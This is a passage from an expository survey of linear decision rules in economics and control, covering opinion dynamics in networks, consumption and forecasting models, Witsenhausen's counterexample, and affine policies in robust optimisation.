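A more basic limit is that people choose only m and k. They can't change how they divide their attention among neighbours or use any other kind of rule. Banerjee and Compte acknowledge that without the restriction, the best rule would be the Bayesian one. In a similar setting with noisy reports, the economist Xavier Vives showed that Bayesians eventually learn the truth because they know exactly how to allow for the noise. So lasting disagreement follows from the limits on people's rules as well as from the errors.

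However, Bayesians can also go badly wrong if they misunderstand the people around them. Banerjee and Compte describe a result by Frick and colleagues in which people decide whether to buy a product based on its quality and their own taste, and everyone slightly overestimates how much others like such products. When fewer people buy than expected, observers conclude that the quality is poor. This discourages more people from buying, so sales fall short of expectations again and opinions of the product keep falling. Both Bayesian and DeGroot learners drift away from the truth because they try to reach a consensus that the errors make impossible.

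Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, studies people who receive new signals in every period and can observe one another. In any network, whatever rules they follow, at least one person learns no faster than a fixed limit, and adding more people doesn't raise that limit.

A model can also produce fixed linear weights without assuming them. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), the true state keeps changing, so old opinions go out of date and new information always matters. The model has equilibria in which people combine their neighbours' past estimates with constant weights, much as under the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules. Frongillo and colleagues imposed linear rules in this same setting.

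### Rules that are not linear

Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2024), in *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, replace averaging with a much broader class of rules that must share only three of its properties. If everyone already agrees, nobody changes their mind. If some opinions rise and none fall, nobody's new opinion falls. If all opinions rise by the same amount, every new opinion rises by that amount too.

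Averages have these properties, but so does the median. Someone who hears 1, 2, 3 and 100 would report an average of 26.5 or a median of 2.5. People who take the median largely ignore extreme opinions, which might be sensible if they suspect some neighbours are unreliable.

Agents who follow rules from this broader class may never reach consensus. Suppose two groups of three friends are connected by a single link, and everyone repeatedly takes the median of their own and their neighbours' opinions. Everyone in one group believes 0, and everyone in the other believes 10. The person at the first group's end of the link and their two friends all believe 0, while the outsider believes 10, so the median is 0. The same reasoning applies at the other end, so no one ever changes their opinion. If everyone took an average instead, the two groups would slowly converge.

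Large groups also need more than small individual influence to find the truth. In an earlier draft, *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics* (2019), Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that such groups learn accurately if signal errors are also symmetric. If errors are instead −1 with probability 60% and +1.5 with probability 40%, they still average zero. In a large group where everyone hears everyone, averaging then gives the truth, but the median is too low by 1. They also proved that for every averaging rule that leads large groups to the truth, there are non-linear rules arbitrarily close to it that do not. Golub and Jackson's result therefore depends on people averaging exactly, or on further assumptions about their errors.

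The danger of accumulating errors extends more easily to non-linear rules. Suppose everyone applies a rule with the three properties and then adds the same error of 0.1. Everyone's new opinion is then at least 0.1 above the lowest opinion in the previous round, so the lowest opinion rises by at least 0.1 each round, without limit, whether people take averages or medians. In their 2020 draft, Banerjee and Compte find that some non-linear versions of the DeGroot rule drift even more than the linear one. People who follow such rules also need something to anchor their opinions, although the cube-root formula for the best anchor applies only to Banerjee and Compte's model.

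### Experiments on learning in networks

Early laboratory experiments used very small networks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that Choi, Gale and Kariv found behaviour consistent with Bayesian learning in groups of three. Corazzini and colleagues studied groups of four in which participants could send each other any number, and found that people counted the same information more than once, as the DeGroot rule predicts.

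Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the same experiment with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and 350 students at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City, in 2017. They placed participants in groups of seven and showed them a map of who could see whose guesses. They chose three networks in which Bayesian and DeGroot learners would behave differently.

At the start of each game, the researchers picked one of two bags at random. One held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Each participant received a signal that was right with probability 5/7 and guessed which bag it was. In later rounds, participants saw all their neighbours' past guesses before guessing again. A game lasted six rounds on average. Participants earned money if their guess in one randomly chosen round was correct.

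Participants could only name a bag, so the DeGroot rule here means following the majority of their own and their neighbours' latest guesses. The researchers looked for situations in which a Bayesian would behave differently.

| Behaviour | Bayesian prediction | DeGroot prediction | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close-knit group stays with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed it | 0% | 100% | 94.6% | 30.3% |
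| A participant fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see and more | 0% | – | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A participant responds to a neighbour who has no information that they lack | 0% | – | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| A participant learns which signal most people received, but still changes guess as the DeGroot rule suggests | 0% | 100% | 94.5% | 60.0% |

Some of these percentages rest on few cases. For the students, there were only 33 cases of close-knit groups and 35 in the last row. The prediction about copying also assumes that everyone is a Bayesian and knows that everyone else is. In *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) later showed that even under these assumptions, copying a better-informed neighbour is not always best, because another neighbour may provide news before the better-informed one can pass it on. The correction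 affects only one position in one of the three networks, and they confirm that it doesn't change the experimental results.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated the mixture of learners that best explains each group's guesses over the whole game. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesians, and that the rest followed the DeGroot rule. The standard errors were 13 and 18 percentage points, so the villagers may have included no Bayesians, and the students' share could plausibly be from about 15% to 85%. In both groups, about 13% of guesses were mistakes that neither type of learner would make.

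The villagers and students differed in much besides education, so the experiment can't show what caused the gap. It also doesn't measure the weight m. The estimates allow for only two types of learner, Bayesian and DeGroot, and neither returns to their first signal in every round. Someone who followed the Friedkin–Johnsen rule would therefore appear as one of these types or as a person making mistakes.

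Sharing only yes-or-no guesses can also prevent groups from finding the truth in networks where averaging would succeed. If everyone in a group has more links inside it than outside, DeGroot learners will never change a wrong guess they all share. With averaging, a little outside information would still get through and gradually shift their opinions. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority-following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, between 20% and 25% of households got stuck on the wrong answer.

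Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024) ran three online experiments that left out the network and told participants what a group of people thought. According to *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"*, a Bayesian model predicted changes in belief best overall, but simpler rules fitted a substantial share of participants better. Participants in these experiments did not have to work out whether they were hearing the same information again, which is the step DeMarzo and colleagues expect people to get wrong.

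## How are linear rules used in models of saving and forecasting?

A household deciding how much to save has a harder task than the people in the opinion models, who try to learn one fixed fact. Whatever the household spends now reduces what it can spend later, and it has to guess its future income and interest rates. Economists have simplified both parts, using linear rules for spending and linear equations for forecasting.

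### Spending over a lifetime

Suppose a household starts the year with resources X, including its savings and this year's income. It spends C and keeps the rest, so it will start next year with X − C plus that year's uncertain income. It wants to maximize its expected total utility from consumption over its lifetime, with later years counting slightly less.

The best C balances the value of spending one more unit now against the expected value of having that unit next year. That expected value depends on how the household will spend next year, which depends on the year after, and so on. Economists therefore work backwards from the last year of life, when the household spends everything. With realistic utility functions, each step backwards produces a more complicated curve, and in general no formula describes the result. Economists began to solve realistic versions by computer only in the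 late 1980s.

Before that, they usually assumed either no risk or quadratic utility. With quadratic utility, the value of an extra unit of consumption falls linearly as consumption rises. Only expected income then matters, an instance of certainty equivalence, and consumption is a linear function of X.

With quadratic utility, the spending rule leaves out the effect of income risk, as a two-year example shows. A household earns no interest, values both years equally, and will have an income of either 0.5 or 1.5 next year with equal probability. If it has X available now, it spends (X + 1)/2 this year, the same amount as if next year's income were certain to be 1.

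A more common assumption is constant relative risk aversion, under which a given percentage risk matters equally to rich and poor. If risk aversion is 3, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C³ when consumption is C. This is 8 when consumption is 0.5 and 0.3 when it is 1.5, an average of 4.1, compared with 1 when consumption is 1. Because an extra unit is worth so much in a bad year, the household saves more when it faces risk, which economists call precautionary saving.

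| Resources now | Spending with quadratic utility | Spending with constant relative risk aversion | Spending with constant absolute risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 1.86 |

In the third column, precautionary saving falls from 0.17 to 0.11 as the household gets richer. The consumption function is therefore concave: each extra unit of resources adds less to spending than the one before. Carroll and Kimball (1995) proved this for a broad family of utility functions in *On the Concavity of the Consumption Function*. With constant relative risk aversion, uncertainty about labour income in any future year is normally enough to make the consumption rule concave in every earlier year.

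The last column is one of the exceptions that Carroll and Kimball identify. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a risk of a given size matters equally at every level of wealth, so if only labour income is risky, the household saves the same extra amount, here 0.14, however rich it is. The rule is linear but still includes precautionary saving. Quadratic utility removes precautionary saving altogether, while a linear rule only prevents it from varying with wealth.

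Borrowing limits also make the spending rule nonlinear. With quadratic utility and resources of X = 0.5, the household in the example would like to spend 0.75. If it can't borrow, it spends 0.5 and would also spend all of any small windfall. Above X = 1, it spends only half of a windfall. Carroll and Kimball later showed that such limits create precautionary saving around the point where they bind, even with quadratic utility.

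### Households that spend their current income

The quadratic model predicts that a household changes its consumption only when it gets news. If it knows that its income will rise next year, its current consumption already reflects that. Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates*, found instead that aggregate consumption in the United States also changed when income changed predictably.

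Campbell and Mankiw assumed two kinds of household. One kind looks ahead and consumes its permanent income, roughly the amount it can expect to sustain. The other follows a rule of thumb and spends whatever it currently earns, which is a linear rule with a constant of zero and a weight of 1 on income. If the second kind receives a share λ of all income, a predictable rise of $100 billion in national income raises consumption by λ times $100 billion. They estimated that λ was about a half.

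The forward-looking half explains another pattern in the data, which is that income tends to grow quickly after consumption has been high relative to income. Campbell and Mankiw again put the share at about 50% in *Permanent Income, Current Income, and Consumption* (1990), and argued that changes in the real interest rate could not easily explain the result. In a later comparison of several countries, they gave a range of 35% to 50% for the United States.

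These estimates measure a share of income, not of households, and they can't be used to tell why people spend what they earn. Some may do so out of habit, and others because they want to borrow but can't. Full maximisers who face realistic income risk can also look like rule-of-thumb consumers. If they are fairly impatient, they keep little in savings and may spend 40% or more of a temporary rise in income. Older estimates put the share people actually spend above 20%, while the quadratic model generally implies less than 5%.

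### How good is a linear rule, and can people find it?

Campbell and Mankiw's rule-of-thumb households can't change their rule. In 2001, Allen and Carroll asked how well a household would do if it could choose the best linear rule for its circumstances.

The household in their model has an average income of 1 per year. Its actual income is 0.7, 1 or 1.3, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. It has constant relative risk aversion of 3, values each year's utility 5% less than the previous year's, earns no interest and cannot borrow. It spends

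C = 1 + γ(X − T),

or everything it has if that is less. T is the target level of resources, and γ determines how quickly the household returns to the target. The best values are T = 1.243 and γ = 0.233. Since X includes the current year's income, the household aims to hold about three months' income in savings. With resources of 1.5 it spends 1.06, and with resources of 1 it spends 0.94.

Allen and Carroll measured the loss from the restriction by calculating how much a full maximiser would pay, once, to avoid having to use the linear rule for ever. The average was 0.3% of a year's income, or $120 for a household that earns $40,000 a year. The same household would pay about $22,800 to avoid having to spend everything it had each year. The linear rule does well because resources usually stay near the target, where the true curve is almost straight.

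Allen and Carroll then tested whether households could find a good linear rule by trial and error. They gave each simulated household 20 possible values of γ and 20 of T, making 400 rules. The household used a rule for a number of years, added up its discounted utility, and started again from the same savings. After several trials of every rule, it chose the one with the highest average utility.

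Only 20 of the 400 rules were good, meaning that a full maximiser would pay less than 5% of a year's income to avoid them. Households that started with no savings and tried every rule once for 50 years found a good one 24% of the time. The success rate rose to 68% with 50 such trials per rule and 86% with 200, but testing all 400 rules that many times would take one million and four million years respectively. Even a household that needed to test only four rules would need about 10,000 years.

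Households are slow to learn which saving rule is good because spending more today affects consumption for many years, and luck with income can easily hide the difference between a good rule and a bad one. Compte and Postlewaite's idea that agents learn about rules by using them is plausible for a bidder who takes part in many auctions and soon sees the result of each. Allen and Carroll's households also have a small class of rules, but they get far too little feedback in a lifetime to choose well.

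The search for a good rule in Allen and Carroll's model is very inefficient. Simulated consumers who keep adjusting the coefficients of a linear rule can learn much faster, and end up losing less than 0.5% of consumption compared with full maximisers. Allen and Carroll suggested that people might also learn from one another, since a million households trying different rules would generate a million years of experience in one year.

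However, Yildizoglu, Senegas and Salle (2014), in *Learning the Optimal Buffer-Stock Consumption Rule of Carroll*, found that neither adaptive learning alone nor imitating others reliably led to satisfactory consumption. Their simulated consumers did better when they formed expectations from a mental model that they revised over time. Because these consumers did more than compare the past results of a few rules, their success doesn't support the claim that a small class of rules is easy to learn by experience alone.

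### Forecasting with an equation fitted to past data

The standard assumption about forecasts is rational expectations, which means people's beliefs about future prices match the probabilities the model itself generates. In the main alternative, people act more like statisticians, choosing a simple linear equation and fitting its coefficients to past data.

Suppose farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price of their crop. If they expect a high price they plant more, which lowers the actual price, so that

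price = 15 − 0.5 × expected price.

With rational expectations, farmers expect a price of 10 and the price is 10. Suppose instead that they know nothing about this equation and at first expect 14. The price is then 8. If they forecast each later price as the average of all past prices, they next expect 8, and the price is 11. They then expect 9.5 and the price is 10.25, and after that they expect 9.75 and the price is 10.125. The forecasts approach 10 even though none of the farmers has worked out how the market works.

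If a variable such as rainfall helped predict the price, the farmers could add it to their equation and re-estimate the coefficients after each harvest. Economists call this least-squares learning. Under certain conditions, it leads to rational expectations if their equation includes everything a perfect forecast would use.

### When the equation leaves something out

If a forecasting equation omits something important, its coefficients can still converge, but not to rational expectations. In a restricted perceptions equilibrium, people use a misspecified equation whose coefficients fit the data that the economy generates when everyone uses it. This is close to an equilibrium within the class of allowed rules, except that people choose the coefficients that fit the data, which may not be the ones that earn the most.

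Hommes and Zhu (2014), in *Behavioral learning equilibria*, apply the idea to people who forecast with a first-order autoregression. Such a forecast starts from the average value and adds a fraction β of the latest deviation from it. In Hommes (2017), in *From self-fulfilling mistakes to behavioral learning equilibria*, the main example is an asset that pays an uncertain dividend. Its price is

price today = (forecast of next period's price + expected dividend) / R,

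where R is 1 plus the interest rate. A fraction ρ of any deviation in the dividend carries over to the next period. With rational expectations, the price depends only on the dividend and is equally persistent.

The investors in the example ignore dividends when they forecast the price. They also have to forecast next period's price before they see today's, so they apply the fraction β twice:

forecast = average price + β² × (last period's price − average price).

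This forecast affects today's price, which becomes part of the data that investors use to estimate β. In equilibrium, β must equal the actual correlation between one period's price and the next. Given a belief β, Hommes and Zhu show that this correlation is

F(β) = (β² + Rρ)/(ρβ² + R).

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and ρ is 0.9. If investors believe that prices are as persistent as dividends, so that β = 0.9, the actual correlation is 0.987. If they revise β to 0.987, the correlation rises to 0.996. The process settles at about 0.997, where the believed and actual correlations are equal.

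High persistence can produce something like a bubble. If the average price is 1 and last period's price was 1.2, investors forecast a price of about 1.199. Today's price is then 1.19 even if the dividend is back at its average, whereas with rational expectations it would be 1. Over time, the variance of prices is about 2.5 times as high as with rational expectations, although investors' forecasts are right on average.

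But an investor who also used the price from the period before last would cut their mean squared error by about two-thirds. The equilibrium lasts only because every investor keeps to a first-order autoregression, which makes β match only the correlation between neighbouring periods.

In other cases the mistake is much harder to notice. Hommes describes a fishery model in which prices follow a non-linear, chaotic process with some noise. People who fit a first-order autoregression estimate a coefficient β of about −0.87. Their forecasting errors are uncorrelated over time, and a standard statistical test does not reject their equation at the 10% level.

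A simple forecasting equation can also produce several equilibria where rational expectations would give only one. When Hommes and Zhu applied first-order autoregressions to a standard model of inflation, they found equilibria with autoregressive coefficients of 0.31, 0.74 and 0.996. Learning can lead to the lowest or the highest, depending on where it starts. In one simulation, people settled on the low value when inflation began at 2.8% and on the high value when it began at 10%. A large shock could therefore make inflation persistent because people learn to expect it to persist.

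### Forecasting from average wealth

In models with many different households, each household must forecast wages and interest rates to decide how much to save. Wages and interest rates depend on how much capital the economy has, which depends on how much everyone saves. If consumption were a linear function of wealth with the same slope for everyone, total saving would depend only on average wealth, but with a concave consumption function it also depends on how wealth is distributed. A full maximiser must therefore keep track of how wealth is distributed across the whole population.

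In a 1998 model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, households forecast next quarter's average capital from this quarter's alone, using one linear equation in logarithms for good times and another for bad times. Krusell and Smith first guessed the coefficients, then solved for how households would save, simulated the economy, and fitted the equations to the simulated data. They repeated the process until the coefficients stopped changing. The result has the form of a restricted perceptions equilibrium, although only the forecasts have to be linear, and households can still use any saving rule.

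The equations were very accurate. They explained 99.9998% of the variance in next quarter's capital, with a typical error of about 0.003%. The high percentage means little by itself, because capital changes slowly and is easy to predict one quarter ahead. But the errors also stay small over longer horizons. About 96% of a deviation in capital lasts into the next quarter, so a typical error repeated every quarter in the same direction would eventually make the forecast wrong by only about 0.1%.

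The two-year example suggests why average capital is almost enough. With constant relative risk aversion, two households with resources of 1 and 3 spend 2.72 in total. If each had 2 instead, they would spend 2.73. The consumption function is only slightly concave over this range, so sharing the wealth equally has little effect on total spending. In Krusell and Smith's model, the function bends sharply only for very poor households, and they own so little capital that they hardly affect the total.

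Economists often treat Krusell and Smith's method as a way to approximate rational expectations rather than as a theory of how people think. But the method is accurate because saving behaviour in the model is nearly linear, and it may not be as accurate in an economy where the distribution of wealth matters more.

### Moll's case against rational expectations

Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that economists should drop rational expectations about prices in such models. Households in these models care about prices, not the distribution of wealth itself. But under rational expectations, someone considering a mortgage would have to forecast everyone's assets to forecast interest rates, and Moll finds it self-evident that nobody does this.

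A full maximiser needs to know the distribution of wealth as well as today's prices, because two economies with the same interest rate today but different distributions of wealth may have different rates next year. If a modeller divides households into 100,000 groups by wealth and income, each household's decision can depend on the size of every group. Mathematicians have nicknamed this problem the "Monster equation". In an early version of his essay, Moll complained that rational expectations "unnecessarily complicates computations", because economists struggle to solve a problem that real households don't attempt.

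These models are hard to solve only because of what households have to forecast. Once households' decisions are known, a computer can easily track how the distribution of wealth changes. If households forecast prices directly, the modeller can keep a detailed economy while giving them a much simpler problem. Moll hopes this will allow economists to study financial crises, which the usual shortcuts handle badly because they assume the economy stays close to its normal state.

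Moll also doubts that households forecast the way Krusell and Smith assume, and knows of no evidence that people use average wealth to predict interest rates. Moll prefers a variant of their method in which households forecast future prices from current ones. However, this objection concerns the realism of the households and hardly affects the model's predictions, because forecasts from average capital are very accurate in Krusell and Smith's own economy.

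Moll proposes three tests for any replacement for rational expectations. It should make each household's problem easier to solve, agree with evidence on people's expectations, and let beliefs change when the behaviour of prices changes, including after a change of policy (the Lucas critique). Several popular behavioural models fail the first test because they assume people start with the rational forecast and then distort it, and computing that forecast still requires solving the Monster equation.

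One alternative is to take people's expectations from surveys and calculate the prices at which markets clear, given those expectations. This captures the wide disagreement among respondents. But expectations may change when policies do, so researchers would have to ask people what they would expect under each hypothetical policy.

Under least-squares learning, households keep re-estimating their forecasting equations, so their beliefs adjust automatically. Unlike in Krusell and Smith's model, the coefficients change over time, and these changes can help to produce booms and busts. Moll cites Jacobson's model of the US housing boom of the 2000s, in which households learn about house prices this way. A restricted perceptions equilibrium could describe where such learning ends up.

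Another possibility is reinforcement learning, a method from computer science in which agents learn from experience how valuable different actions are. They need no forecasting equation, so the modeller doesn't have to choose one. Moll suspects that such agents might end up too close to rational to match the survey evidence, and that they might be too simple to be believable because they have no understanding of how the economy works.

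Moll offers these as directions for research and admits in a footnote, "I only know the problem, not the solution!" In 2025, Moll and the mathematician Lenya Ryzhik followed up the essay with work on mean field games without rational expectations. Mean field games are a mathematical approach to large populations of interacting agents.

Dropping rational expectations also brings back the problem of choosing a rule class. People can forecast prices from the last price, the last ten prices or the share of households with mortgages, and Hommes and Zhu's investors show how much one extra variable can matter. Moll's tests narrow the choice but do not settle it. Moll also warns that learning may be slow, or may never converge if the economy keeps changing. Allen and Carroll's households had only two coefficients to learn in an economy that never changed, yet most would have died long before finding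 a good rule.

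## How much does an agent lose by keeping to a linear rule?

The agents in the earlier models lose very different amounts by keeping to linear rules. Allen and Carroll's households lost only about 0.3% of a year's income by using the best linear saving rule, but a lone oil company could have raised its expected profit by over 40% by giving up its fixed multiple. The loss depends on how sharply the best rule bends and how often the agent's observations fall where it bends. There is no general limit on the loss. In one well-known problem with two decision-makers, the quantity they try to minimize can be over a thousand times as large under the best linear rules as under non-linear ones.

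### What linear rules leave out

A linear rule gives each observation a fixed weight, regardless of its size or the values of the others. An agent who follows one cannot use a threshold, such as reordering only when stock falls below 20 units. The agent's response also cannot level off, as a firm's output does at full capacity, or change slope gradually, as spending does when precautionary saving shrinks with wealth.

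Linear rules also exclude interactions, where the meaning of one observation depends on another. Suppose that two switches are each independently equally likely to be up or down, and that a lamp is on only when they match. If up and on count as 1, and down and off as −1, the lamp's state is the product of the two switch positions, but it has zero covariance with either one. The best linear rule therefore always gives 0 and has a mean squared error of 1, while an agent who multiplies the two observations makes no errors.

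Finally, the best weight may depend on the size of the signal. In the estimation problem, let the state have mean 0 and variance 4, and suppose that one reading in 20 comes from a faulty instrument whose errors have a variance of 100 instead of 1. The best linear rule then lowers the weight on every reading from 0.8 to 0.4 and has a mean squared error of 2.39. The best unrestricted rule has a mean squared error of 1.17. Its estimate is 1.6 after a reading of 2 and 3.6 after a reading of 5, but only 0.4 after a reading of 10, because a reading that large is almost certainly faulty.

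### The same variance with a different shape

Changing the state's distribution can have a large effect even if the errors remain normal. For example, suppose the state is either −2 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 4. The observation x still has an independent normal error with variance 1.

The best linear rule is still 0.8x, with a mean squared error of 0.8, because the means, variances and covariance have not changed. An agent restricted to linear rules therefore behaves as it would if the state were normal.

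A full maximiser works out how likely each of the two states is. After an observation x, the odds that the state is 2 rather than −2 are e⁴ˣ to 1, so the best report, which is the average state given x, is 2·tanh(2x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When x is 0.5, the state is 88% likely to be 2 and the best report is 1.52, but the linear agent reports only 0.4. When x is 3, the best report is almost exactly 2, but the linear agent reports 2.4, which is higher than either possible state.

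Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that the best rule for any pair of states −a and a is a·tanh(ax). Its mean squared error is a²·exp(−a²/2) times the average of 1/cosh(aZ), where Z is a standard normal variable. For a = 2 this error is about 0.27, so the linear agent's error is nearly three times as large.

| Possible states | Error of the best linear rule | Error of the best rule |
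|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

When the two states are close together, the best rule is almost straight over the range where most observations fall, so an agent loses very little by keeping to a linear rule. When they are far apart, a full maximiser can nearly always identify the state from a single observation and discard the noise. The linear agent has to put a weight close to 1 on the observation to reach the right level, so it keeps almost all of the noise.

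The non-linear rule is risky if the agent is unsure of the environment. If the state is normally distributed, reporting 2·tanh(2x) gives a mean squared error of about 1.70, which is worse than reporting x. The linear rule's error is 0.8 whether the state is normal or has only two values. The agent would need to be at least 63% sure that the state has only two values to expect a lower error from the non-linear rule. An agent who knows only the means, variances and covariance can guarantee an error of 0.8 with the linear rule, and no other rule guarantees less, because 0.8 is the lowest possible error in the normal case.

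### Witsenhausen's counterexample

An agent who acts alone has to take the environment as given. When two agents act in turn, the first can change what the second has to estimate, and then linear rules can do badly even if all the underlying variables are normal. Before 1968, some control theorists conjectured that nobody could gain from non-linear rules in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise. Witsenhausen pointed out that they had proved this only for a single decision-maker with perfect memory, and gave a small counterexample to the general conjecture.

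The problem begins with a normally distributed state x₀, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, at a cost of k²u₁². The second controller sees the new state, x₁ = x₀ + u₁, with a normal error of variance 1, and chooses u₂. The final cost is (x₁ − u₂)². Both controllers aim to minimise the average total cost.

The first controller can move the state accurately, but doing so adds to the total cost, while the second can act without adding to the cost but sees the state only through noise. If the second controller also knew x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could set u₂ = x₀, and the total cost would be zero.

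Researchers usually set k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Witsenhausen showed that two linear solutions then tie for best, each with a cost of 0.96. In one, the first controller leaves about 96% of the state in place, and nearly all the cost comes from the second controller's estimation error. In the other, the first controller removes about 96% of the state, and nearly all the cost comes from that removal.

In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves every positive state to 5 and every negative state to −5. Moving a state of 3 or 7 costs 0.04 × 2² = 0.16, and the average cost over all states is 0.404. The second controller faces a two-point problem like the one above, and its best rule is 5·tanh(5y), where y is the noisy observation. The second controller would confuse 5 with −5 less than once in three million cases, so its errors add only about 0.00002 to the cost. The total is less than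 half that of the best linear pair. Moving the state to 4 or −4 instead would reduce the total further, to about 0.365.

The first controller's action thus also serves as a signal. The controllers cannot send each other messages, but they can agree in advance that x₁ will take only certain values, which makes the noisy observation easy to interpret. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) describes this as regulating the state and encoding it in a single action. If the first controller follows a linear rule, the new state is still normally distributed and only its variance can change. Non-linear rules can do better because they can also change the shape of the distribution.

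The controllers can obtain this gain only by changing their rules together because, as in Kyle's model, the best reply to a linear rule is linear. Economists who check a linear equilibrium by asking whether one agent would gain by switching rules would therefore miss the whole loss.

Witsenhausen knew that a two-level rule was far from optimal, and other researchers have since found better rules. Most of these have more levels, with a slight slope within each.

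| First controller's rule | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Two levels | 0.404 |
| Four levels | 0.190 |
| Five sloped levels | 0.1701 |
| Ten sloped levels | 0.16692 |

In *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) collected the earlier records and found the ten-level rule. Going from eight levels to ten reduced the cost by less than one part in 500,000. In *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, Tseng (2019) used a general search program to reach a cost of 0.166897, which he described as very close to the best known result, from 2017. The best known cost is therefore about 0.167, less than a fifth of the cost with a linear rule.

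The ratio can be far larger with other parameters. When k is 0.01 and σ is 100, the best linear cost is 0.9999. If the first controller rounds the state to the nearest multiple of 10 and the second rounds its observation the same way, the total cost is about 0.0009. Mitter and Sahai proved in 1999 that the ratio has no upper limit.

In other cases linear rules are the best, and Lu and Li (2026) worked out exactly which cases in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. If σ is at most 0.5, the best rules are linear for every k. If σ is larger, they are linear only when the penalty for moving the state is large enough. This requires k to be at least 1.57 when σ is 1 and at least 1.98 when σ is 5. The threshold approaches 2 as σ grows.

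Beyond this boundary, agents may still lose little by keeping to linear rules. Lu and Li searched numerically at 106 combinations of k and σ where non-linear rules are optimal, and found a measurable improvement on the best linear pair at only 39 of them. They also proved that in this region the best first rule never settles into a simple pattern for extreme states, so no rule made of finitely many polynomial pieces can be exactly optimal. The rules in the table are therefore all approximations.

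Whether linear rules are optimal also depends on the form of the cost. Bansal and Basar showed in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* that they are optimal in a family of similar problems whenever the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, because expanding (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² gives −2u₁u₂. If the second controller had to match the original state x₀ instead of the altered one, this term would disappear and the best rules would be linear.

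Zhu and Başar study a chain of controllers in which each sees only a noisy version of the state that the previous one left. If all but the last must use linear rules, the benefit of signalling disappears as the variance of the initial state grows, however many controllers there are. The lowest cost then approaches what the last controller could achieve if the others did nothing.

### Guarantees for the worst case

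Linear rules often look better when the decision-maker cares about the worst outcome rather than the average. In robust optimisation, the uncertain quantities can take any value in a known set, and the aim is to minimise the highest possible cost. Researchers in this field call linear rules affine policies.

Suppose a shop has run out of a product and will receive orders for between 0 and 200 units. Once it sees the orders, it can buy up to 100 units from its supplier. The best rule is to buy whatever customers want, up to 100, which leaves the shop at most 100 units short. A linear rule of always buying half of what customers want has the same worst case, but it does worse at most other levels of demand. If all levels of demand are equally likely, the shop is 50 units short on average, compared with 25 under the best rule.

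The affine rule succeeds because the shortage is a convex function of demand, so the worst case occurs at one end of the range. The rule only has to match the best possible rule at the two ends, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Matching it at every extreme is much harder with more uncertain quantities. Ten separate demands, each with its own range, have 1,024 combinations of extremes, but an affine rule has only 11 coefficients.

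Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved that affine rules can achieve the lowest worst-case cost in a class of problems with many periods. In these problems, a firm manages a single stock, and its orders must stay within fixed limits. In each period, a shock changes the stock by an amount within a known range. The cost of ordering is proportional to the amount ordered, and the cost of having too much or too little stock is convex.

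The best rule in this problem, written as a function of current stock, has three pieces. The firm orders as much as it can when stock is very low, as little as it can when stock is very high, and just enough to reach a target in between. The affine rule instead makes each order a weighted sum of all past shocks. If the stock costs are made of straight pieces, a firm can find the best weights by linear programming, a standard method that solves large problems quickly. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that slight changes to their assumptions are enough to invalidate the result.

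Affine rules can double an agent's worst-case cost, as a small example shows. Two shocks, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1. After seeing them, a firm must set aside one reserve of at least |a + b| and another of at least |a − b|. These two requirements never add up to more than 2. An affine rule for the first reserve must give at least 2 when both shocks are 1 and when both are −1, so it also gives at least 2 halfway between, when both are 0. By the same reasoning, the second reserve is at least 2 when both shocks are 0. The firm then sets aside at least 4 in total when it needs nothing, whereas a rule that matched each requirement exactly would never set aside more than 2.

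Bertsimas and Goyal (2012), in *On the Power and Limitations of Affine Policies in Two-Stage Adaptive Optimization*, studied how much a firm can lose by using an affine rule when it makes one decision before the uncertainty is resolved and another afterwards. Affine rules are optimal if the set of possible values is a simplex, such as a triangle in two dimensions, because an affine rule can match the best decision at every corner. For other sets, under a condition on the first decision's constraints, the worst-case cost of the best affine rule is at most on the order of √m times the lowest possible, where m is the number of constraints. Some problems come close to this limit.

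Later researchers found much better guarantees for particular uncertainty sets. El Housni and Goyal (2021) studied "budgeted" uncertainty, where many quantities can take bad values but only a limited number can do so at once. For a broad class of such problems with n decision variables, the factor is at most on the order of log n / log log n, which grows far more slowly than a square root. They also showed that no practical algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor for all these problems, whatever kind of rule it uses.

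### When a smaller class predicts better

So far, the agent has known the best rule in each class, but finding it can be difficult, partly because of the calculation required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strict expected utility theory requires the person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

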